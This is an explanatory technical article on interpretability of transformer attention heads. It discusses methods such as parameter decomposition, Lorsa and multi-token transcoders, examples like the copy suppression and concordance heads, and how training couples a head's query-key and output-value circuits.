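The researchers applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. The decomposition used about 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position. With random factors, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, about the level it had reached after 27% of its training. The predictions partly held up after 20 steps of searching for damaging factors but collapsed after 160. The components therefore capture much, but far from all, of what the model does.

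In the second of the four layers, every query and key component had its weight spread across more than one head. Weight in a head does not prove that a component matters there. Removing the query and key pair behind attention to recent tokens gave stronger evidence, because it affected every head that had attended strongly to those tokens.

Other units are more localised. One query component responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and has most of its weight in heads 1.3 and 1.5. It works with one key component for "it" and another that responds most to "there", so that a verb such as "is" attends to the "it" or "there" that introduces it. The match with "it" is imprecise, and the verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

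On the QK side, a reason for attending corresponds to a pair of components, one query and one key. The layer uses 15 query components and 48 key components, which could form 720 pairs. The method does not assign an output to each pair, so researchers have to check which value components are necessary on the same tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some components took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the component's reading direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. They added the penalty on frequent use for this reason.

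It is also unclear how well the method works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to a matrix from a layer of neurons in Gemma-2-2B. A language model was given four examples that activated a component and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 62% for components from the paper's own method. That method links each component to a feature in the activations and learns to reproduce the matrix's output, rather than relying on the model's final predictions.

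This comparison comes from the developers of the competing method and does not involve attention weights. Cao and colleagues also stopped requiring that the model tolerate the removal of unneeded components in any combination, because this requirement had mixed or negative effects in their tests. When they applied their method to attention in GPT-2 small, they found components for known roles, including one in head 3.0 for repeated names and one in head 5.5 for induction.

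### When one copying rule becomes many units

Several of these methods give each unit a single output direction. Luger and colleagues object that this splits rules that need many directions across many units, such as copying in an induction head or writing the next item in a series. A copying rule that moves 64 independent directions needs at least 64 such units, and a method that rewards having few active units may use many more.

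In Pythia-160M, Lorsa has separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations, in Italian, and after "and" or "with". In one layer, three units have the same description, "abbreviations in parentheses". Several units may serve one purpose, so counting units could overstate the number of purposes.

If the objection holds, the units would be too narrow but not mixed. Luger and colleagues point out that a mixed head can write unrelated behaviours along different directions, so units with one output direction can in principle separate them. Such units can also capture a behaviour spread across heads, because the heads' outputs add up to one vector. But each unit would cover only part of a rule, and researchers would have to put the parts back together.

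One method groups features that use the same mixture of heads. Jermyn and colleagues found that induction features often had nearly identical mixtures, so one could treat them as a single rule with many outputs. But grouping by attention pattern cannot distinguish a copying head from the toy head that outputs information about both dates and brackets, so someone still has to check whether one description covers the outputs.

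Parameter decomposition discourages splitting during training. Suppose two components are enough for some computation, but the method learns many overlapping ones, each suited to a narrow set of inputs. On any one input, the method would mark only one of them as necessary. When the random or damaging factors leave the others switched on, their outputs add up to a vector that is too large and points in the wrong direction, so the error rises.

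Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the method produces ever narrower components when more are available. When they varied the number available eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, which shows that it does not. Transcoders given larger dictionaries, by contrast, used almost all the extra features. A broad copying rule still needs several components, because each has only one direction. The researchers have a way to cluster components into larger units but rarely used it, because most components made sense individually.

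Allowing larger units from the start may work better. Jermyn and colleagues see value in transcoders whose features vary in size and can move several dimensions of information. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of one-dimensional heads can't reproduce every real head well. Consistent with this view, Lorsa performs worse when its QK circuits are small, and QK diagonalization fits poorly with single numbers. If most units need two to six dimensions, researchers could probably study them with existing techniques. Units that need nearly the full head dimension would be much harder to understand, even if each had only one purpose.

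### Splitting a single head

Luger and colleagues propose rebuilding their mixed head from several heads with one behaviour each, a smaller test that does not require decomposing a whole layer.

We can split the toy head with two attention rules and a copying OV circuit into two heads, one with $W_{QK}=8\,a_1b_1^{\top}$ for years and another with $W_{QK}=8\,a_2b_2^{\top}$ for newlines. At "776", the year head attends to "1" as before. But the newline head has no match, so it spreads its attention evenly over all ten sources and adds an average of them to the output.

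Each head therefore needs a token to attend to when its rule does not apply. Suppose the original head and both new heads can also attend to a first token that scores 6 and writes nothing. At "776", the original head and the year head both give "1" a weight of 0.88. The newline head puts 98% of its attention on the first token and adds very little, so the two new heads together nearly reproduce the original.

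The split would fail if both rules applied at the same destination and pointed to different sources. In the original head, the two sources would compete in one softmax and get a weight of 0.47 each. In separate heads, each would get 0.88, so the output would be almost twice as large. The real head should mostly avoid this problem because its three behaviours start from different kinds of token.

Splitting a head into new heads that reproduce its output does not show that the original was mixed, because any head can be split this way. We can write $W_{OV}$ as a sum of two matrices and give each to a head with the original QK circuit. Both heads then have the original attention pattern, and their outputs add up exactly to the original output. For example, we could split a pure copying head into one head for words that start with A to M and another for all other words. A split is evidence of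 mixing only if the new heads serve unrelated purposes that no single description covers.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a split. The components that Cao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small come close, since they isolate parts of individual heads. But they mostly correspond to roles that researchers already knew, and Cao and colleagues were not trying to rebuild a mixed head from a few single-purpose ones. Luger and colleagues would also like to see Lorsa and multi-token transcoders applied to a few early heads whose behaviours are already clear, which would make it easy to check whether the methods separate those behaviours.

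## Why a head can be clean on one side and mixed on the other

The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the year and newline rules seems mixed on both sides, since its behaviours form separate clusters in its outputs as well as in its queries and keys. Other heads seem to vary on only one side. Some attend for many apparent reasons but always copy what they attend to, while others attend in one way but carry many kinds of information.

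### Why mixing one side costs less than mixing both

Suppose a head attends to a token under three unrelated conditions and writes three unrelated kinds of information each time. What it writes does not depend on the destination, so each condition triggers all three outputs, giving nine behaviours. If only one output is useful for each condition, six of the nine behaviours are unwanted, like "keep … in bay". A head with three conditions and one output has only three behaviours, all of them useful if the output suits every condition. A head with one condition and three outputs also has three behaviours.

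A head can attend to tokens for many different reasons and still copy in every case, because the information at the source is often useful however the head found it. Similarly, a head that always attends to the previous token can have many different outputs, because later layers may use the previous word, its tense, or whether it opened a bracket. The year and newline head can be mixed on both sides because its rules lead to different source tokens. A "1" and a newline contain different features, so each can trigger its own output.

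Mixing also has different drawbacks in the two circuits. If two rules apply at the same destination and give equal scores to different sources, softmax leaves neither source more than half the attention. But a head can write two outputs at full strength if they are at right angles. A head can therefore hold many reasons for attending with little interference if they rarely apply at the same destination. It can also hold many outputs, even if they often occur together, until it runs out of separate directions.

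### When the two circuits share weights

A head's query-key circuit can be mixed while its output-value circuit stays clean, or the reverse, only if training can adjust the two separately. In a standard head they have separate weights, and *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) shows that, in an idealised model of attention, neither circuit determines the other. For any fixed attention matrix, every possible value matrix is the right one for some language. This result covers all mathematically possible languages, so it does not establish how closely where a head attends is linked to what it writes in a model of English.

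Some newer designs do share weights. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) describes multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values into a single low-dimensional vector. *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2026) goes further and uses the same vector as both key and value. In language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 3.1%.

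Even a head that uses the same matrix for keys and values can be clean on one side and mixed on the other. For example, the toy head attends from "776" to "1" and writes about dates and brackets. Its shared matrix could store "this token is 1" in the first coordinate, "the word before is a month" in the second and "a bracket is open" in the third. With a query of (8, 0, 0), only the first coordinate affects the score. If the output matrix ignores that coordinate, the head writes only about dates and brackets. The QK circuit is therefore clean and the OV circuit is mixed, although both read the source through the same weights. The disadvantage is that the features for attending and the features for writing must share the same 64 dimensions.

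### Varied attending with uniform writing

The head that matched "gleam" with the line break after "dream" combines a loose search with ordinary copying. To see what it wrote, Luger and colleagues used OV attribution, which splits a head's output into pairs of one feature read at the source and one feature written at the destination. The largest pair linked "current token is a newline" to "say a newline", just as in an induction head that matches exact tokens. The head differed from ordinary induction only in its QK circuit.

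The same head also performs ordinary induction. In the same text, it attends from the end of "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". A repeated word also repeats its sound, so a search for similar sounds could account for both this match and the rhyme, and the QK circuit need not be mixed. Even if the head matches words and sounds separately, it uses both matches to find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and to continue the current one in the same way. This looks like one broad rule, although the evidence for the rhyme comes from a single example.

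Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, match opposites, or match "aunt" with "uncle", and one that matches the first item of one list with the first item of another. Induction heads in early layers often match exact tokens, while those in the middle layers tend to match more loosely. In Chris Olah's notes for Anthropic, an induction head has the OV circuit of an ordinary copying head, so the same kind of OV circuit can be paired with many different QK circuits.

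#### The answer selection head

The answer selection head is harder to judge. Kamath and colleagues first studied it on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The "correct answer" features were active at "1945", next to option B, where information about the letter "B" was also present. At the end of the prompt, a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question matched the "correct answer" features, so the head attended to "1945" and copied the "B". When they weakened the "correct answer" features at option B and added them at A or C, the model's answer changed.

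None of the ordinary text on which the head was most active involved multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found it active in a function that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, the head copied something from a position that the model had marked as relevant, but the features differed. The query feature for multiple-choice questions, for example, never occurred with the key feature for sentiment. So the head could have one rule for relevant content or many separate rules that happen to look alike.

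To find out, the researchers examined its virtual weights, meaning the interactions between features that follow from the head's weights, whether or not the features ever occur together. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the key weights and looked for other features that ended up pointing in a similar direction:

$$\text{similarity}(f_i,f_j)=\frac{(W_Kf_i)\cdot(W_Kf_j)}{\lVert W_Kf_i\rVert\,\lVert W_Kf_j\rVert}$$

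Suppose two features are at right angles in the residual stream, but the key weights map them to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is now 0.98, and a query of (8, 0) gives both a score of 8. The head treats them as the same feature, even if they never appear in the same text. If the key weights had mapped them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head could respond to either one without responding to the other.

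The key weights merge "correct answer" with signs of relevant content, many of which have little to do with multiple-choice questions. The query side gave a similar result. The year rule showed no merging with unrelated features.

This test shows whether a head merges features, but not whether the features are related. A head that merged its year and newline rules would give the same result, although no single description covers both rules. Calling the answer selection head monosemantic therefore also requires judging that its merged features share a meaning. The researchers tentatively concluded that the features do, but checked only a handful of examples.

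A more direct test would replace the "correct answer" feature at "1945" with the key feature for sentiment. If the head has one broad rule, it should still attend to "1945", even though the multiple-choice query and the sentiment key never occur together in ordinary text. If it has separate rules, its attention should drop.

#### The concordance and discordance heads

In the heads that check statements, the QK circuit accounts for even more of the behavior. When Kamath and colleagues asked whether a banana is yellow, a feature for plausible properties activated and led to the answer "Yes". When they asked whether a banana is red, a feature for discordant statements led to "No". Both features got their input from the word "banana". The inputs varied somewhat between the prompts, but they were mostly generic noun features and some banana features, and nothing in them explained why the answers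 differed.

This happened because different heads attended to "banana" depending on whether the color fit. The concordance heads wrote "plausible property", and the discordance heads wrote "discordant statement". For example, a concordance head might give "banana" 0.9 of its attention when the color fits and 0.1 when it does not. It writes the same vector at two strengths, so the attention weight indicates whether the color fits.

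Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, the heads seem to check directly whether two features go together. The same heads also check sums, so their QK circuits respond to very different material, but there is some evidence for a general rule in the QK matrices. Their eigenvalues are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads, as we would expect if the first group responds to agreement and the second to disagreement.

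However, a further experiment suggests that each concordance head may check less than this rule implies. Amplifying the output of a single head could reverse the model's answer, but concordance heads needed a stronger intervention to turn "No" into "Yes" than discordance heads did to turn "Yes" into "No". The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the statement must pass all of these checks before the model accepts it. For example, we can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 from its size alone, but an answer of plausible size can still be wrong. If the researchers are right, a head might check colors and intervals between numbers but few other properties, and its QK circuit would look more like a mixture of specific tests than a general rule.

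The evidence for uniform writing is also incomplete. The researchers traced the heads' outputs for the banana prompts, but for the sums they describe only where the heads attended and which features matched. They do not know exactly which source information the OV circuits turn into a judgement.

### Uniform attending with varied writing

The opposite arrangement is harder to find in a single head. The best large-scale evidence comes from the multi-token transcoders that Jermyn and colleagues trained. Two features with the same mixture of heads attend in the same way and can differ only in the information they move. When the researchers grouped features by their mixtures, they found one group for induction, another for induction in code, one that tracks the current token's position in a sentence or clause, and one that probably helps predict delimiters.

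They used the sizes of these groups to estimate how much information each way of attending carries. Since each feature can write only one direction, they expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Instead, the sizes followed a power law, with larger groups steadily rarer but no gap between small and large. This held as they varied the number of groups over many orders of magnitude.

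A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers gave a similar result when Jermyn and colleagues grouped its features by how strongly each feature drew on each head. They infer that ways of attending range continuously from those that move one kind of information to those that move large parts of the residual stream. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary, like findings a colleague might share at a lab meeting. One reason for caution is that k-means, their grouping method, always produces the requested number of groups, even if the data contain no natural groups.

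The features in one of these groups may all follow one copying rule, so the group does not establish that a head has a clean QK circuit and a mixed OV circuit. Their shared attention pattern could also come from a mixed QK circuit. If several features relied only on the year and newline head, they would all share its attention pattern, which combines unrelated reasons for attending.

#### The previous-token rule in a small model

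A previous-token head should be a better place to look, because it has one simple reason for attending. In Olah's description for Anthropic, the head reads any feature $X$ and writes $\text{prev}(X)$. If the previous position already contains information about the token before it, the head may copy that too, as "previous of previous". The content varies widely, but this one description still covers the OV circuit.

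Bushnaq and colleagues report that attention to the previous token uses non-overlapping subspaces in the OV circuit. They compared different heads with one another, so this result does not show that one head writes several separate kinds of information. They used five of the six heads in one layer, leaving out head 1.4, which showed little sign of the previous-token rule.

Overall, the overlaps were close to those between random matrices. Head 1.1 follows the previous-token rule most strongly. Its reading directions overlapped with those of heads 1.0 and 1.2 about as much as chance would predict, and with those of the other two heads much less. We would also expect random-level overlap if the heads had not divided up the work, so only the lower values support the idea that they carry different information. The comparison does not test whether any single OV circuit is mixed. Head 1.1 is also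 not a clean example on the QK side, because it attends to punctuation and other boundaries in the text as well as to the previous token.

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from larger models. In Llama-3.1 8B, a linear combination of the keys from five other heads accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in a typical head's keys. To see how such similarities develop, the researchers measured how many directions the heads in each layer had in common in saved copies of OLMo-2 7B from different stages of training. For example, if two heads each read 64 directions but read only 100 different directions between them, they have 28 in common.

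After 100 training steps, the heads in a layer shared fewer than five directions for queries, keys or values. The number of shared directions then grew fastest for keys and more slowly for queries, but hardly changed for values. This suggests that heads in the same layer come to use similar information about a source to decide whether to attend to it, but write different information from it. Their attention patterns can still differ, because the same keys can produce different attention scores with different queries. Like the comparison of previous-token heads, this result shows how content varies between heads and doesn't measure how many kinds of content a single head writes.

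#### Two matches with similar content

Bushnaq and colleagues also found that the key component for punctuation and other boundaries often matters on the same tokens as at least 17 value components. The model can therefore attend to tokens for one reason and take many kinds of information from them, though the value components most closely associated with this key component also respond to punctuation and similar tokens.

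The two matches that link verbs such as "is" to "it" and "there" hardly differ in content. Four value components are especially likely to matter at the source in both cases, and a fifth is associated only with "there". Together they seem to carry both grammatical information and information about content. At first sight, the head seems to have two reasons for attending but almost the same output for both.

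But the reasons are closely related. Both help the model recognise constructions such as "it is" and "there is", and the key component for "there" also responds to "it". The two matches often lead to the same word, so unsurprisingly they go with the same value components. One of the four shared components also appears in the list for punctuation and other boundaries, which suggests that the model reuses some content for quite different reasons. But these value components are spread over several heads, so the reuse may not happen within one head.

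### A head that may be clean on both sides

A head can also respond to almost any word and still be clean on both sides. The best-studied candidate is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes with one rule. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's probability. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and the head suppresses that prediction, making the correct word, "war", more likely.

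The researchers tested each half of the rule on the weights. For the OV circuit, they calculated what the head would write after attending to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most. The exceptions included many function words, such as "of" and "the". For the QK circuit, they used a predicted token as the query and compared every possible source token. The predicted token itself scored highest in 95.7% of cases. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token rather than a prediction, so the head does not simply look for repeated words.

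They then removed everything from the head that the rule did not cover. On the OV side, they kept only the part of the output that lowered the score of the attended token. On the QK side, they kept the contributions of the 5% of source tokens that the model predicted most strongly at the destination and replaced the others with an average. They measured how much of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions remained:

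| Restriction | Effect that remained |
|---|---|
| OV circuit only | 81.1% |
| QK circuit only | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The table is weak evidence that the rule describes the QK circuit better than the OV circuit, because the QK restriction was mild. It kept the head's actual attention to the selected tokens, whatever had caused it. When the researchers recalculated the attention using only the model's prediction of each source token, 25% of the effect remained, or 61% after they adjusted the method, partly to include related words. Another part of the query clearly matters, but they could not work out what it represents.

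This unexplained part of the query could be a separate reason for the head to attend, but McDougall and colleagues consider that unlikely. A separate reason should sometimes be enough to make the head attend when the prediction plays no role. This rarely happened in the 5% of cases where the head was most useful. In those cases, both parts of the query tended to matter together, so they seem to act jointly, although a separate reason could still appear in text where the head has less effect.

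The same restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though none reached the 76.9% of head 10.7. The rule accounts for only 45% of head 10.7's effect when the effect is measured by how much the head changes the model's loss on each prediction, in either direction.

On real text, the word the head suppressed most strongly was often a relative of the attended word, such as "prison" after attending to "prisons". This makes the rule broader without adding an unrelated output. Earlier researchers had labelled heads of this kind differently depending on the task. The heads seemed to suppress the correct name on prompts with two names, and to do the opposite of induction on repeated random tokens. Head 10.7 scored higher than any other head in GPT-2 small on both tests, and copy suppression explains both results. This is good evidence that a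 head with several apparent roles may be following one rule on each side.

### How training links the two circuits

Although the circuits have separate weights, training does not adjust them independently. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, worked out how each changes during training in a model with a single head. Let $u_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the average of the values that destination $i$ receives. It points in the direction that would make the prediction worse. If $v_j$ is the value vector at source $j$, then $b_{ij}=u_i\cdot v_j$ is negative when attending more to that source would help. The gradient for the attention score $s_{ij}$ is

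$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}=A_{ij}\left(b_{ij}-\sum_k A_{ik}\,b_{ik}\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $A_{ij}$ is the attention from $i$ to $j$. Suppose a destination divides its attention equally between two sources, with $b$ equal to −2 for the first and 0 for the second. The average is −1, so the gradients are −0.5 and 0.5. Training moves against the gradient, which raises the score of the more helpful source and lowers the other.

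The value vectors change in response to where the head attends. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the change is

$$\Delta v_j=-\eta\sum_i A_{ij}\,u_i$$

A destination that attends strongly to a source has more influence on the value there. As that value becomes more useful to the destination, the attention score rises further. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop.

The second formula also suggests that a mixed QK circuit can keep a clean OV circuit when its different reasons for attending require the same output. Suppose two destinations attend to the same source for different reasons, each with a weight of 0.9. If both need the value to move along $d$, their influences add to $1.8\,\eta\,d$, and the shared output becomes stronger. If they need opposite changes, the influences cancel. If one needs $d_1$ and the other needs a perpendicular direction $d_2$, the value moves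 by $0.9\,\eta\,(d_1+d_2)$, and both destinations receive both kinds of information, which pushes the OV circuit towards mixing.

The link between the QK and OV circuits may vary in strength during training. Once a destination attends only to equally helpful sources, the gradient on its attention scores is zero, but the values keep changing as long as the model makes errors. Agarwal and colleagues cite experiments in which attention patterns looked settled while the value vectors continued to develop. An OV circuit might therefore acquire new outputs after the QK circuit has largely stopped changing. The timing may differ in a language model, because Agarwal and colleagues' analysis leaves out the residual stream, layer normalisation and interactions between heads, and their own simulations are small.

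In standard attention, the gradient for the key weights depends on the values through the score gradient. *Keyless Attention* (2026) claims that the gradients for keys and values are fully decoupled in standard attention, which is true only in a narrow sense. The paper studies a design that uses the values in place of keys, so the weights for attending and those for retrieving information appear directly in each other's gradients. Standard attention lacks this direct link.

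#### Evidence from trained transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues made two comparisons in an 18-layer language model to look for signs of this link. If the information a head moves is linked to where the head attends, a method that learns both at once should find better features than one that learns the information first.

The researchers compared multi-token transcoder features with ordinary sparse autoencoder features on the same texts. For each autoencoder feature, they used whichever head moved it most in a given context. The transcoder features looked somewhat cleaner, which the researchers took as only weak evidence for a link. The comparison was also uneven, because transcoder features had the advantage of combining several heads, while only autoencoder features could use a different head in each context. The researchers had not yet tried moving the autoencoder features through all the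 heads.

The second comparison removed this imbalance by restricting every feature to one fixed head. The first model learned its features and how to move them at the same time. The second took its features from a trained sparse autoencoder, and only the decoder that moved them learned from the attention task. The second model's features were much harder to interpret, and when it moved them through a head, they often attended too broadly or mixed unrelated things. It did somewhat better than the first when very few features were active and the error was high, but similarly or substantially worse everywhere else.

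This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, and the researchers conclude that the QK and OV conditions are probably coupled. But another explanation is possible. A sparse autoencoder has to represent everything in the residual stream, including information that no head in the layer moves, so its features might suit attention poorly even if what a head moves were unrelated to where it attends.

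This kind of link can exist even when one side is mixed. Every feature in an induction group has its own content, but they all share the same attention pattern, so we can infer the pattern from the content but not the reverse.
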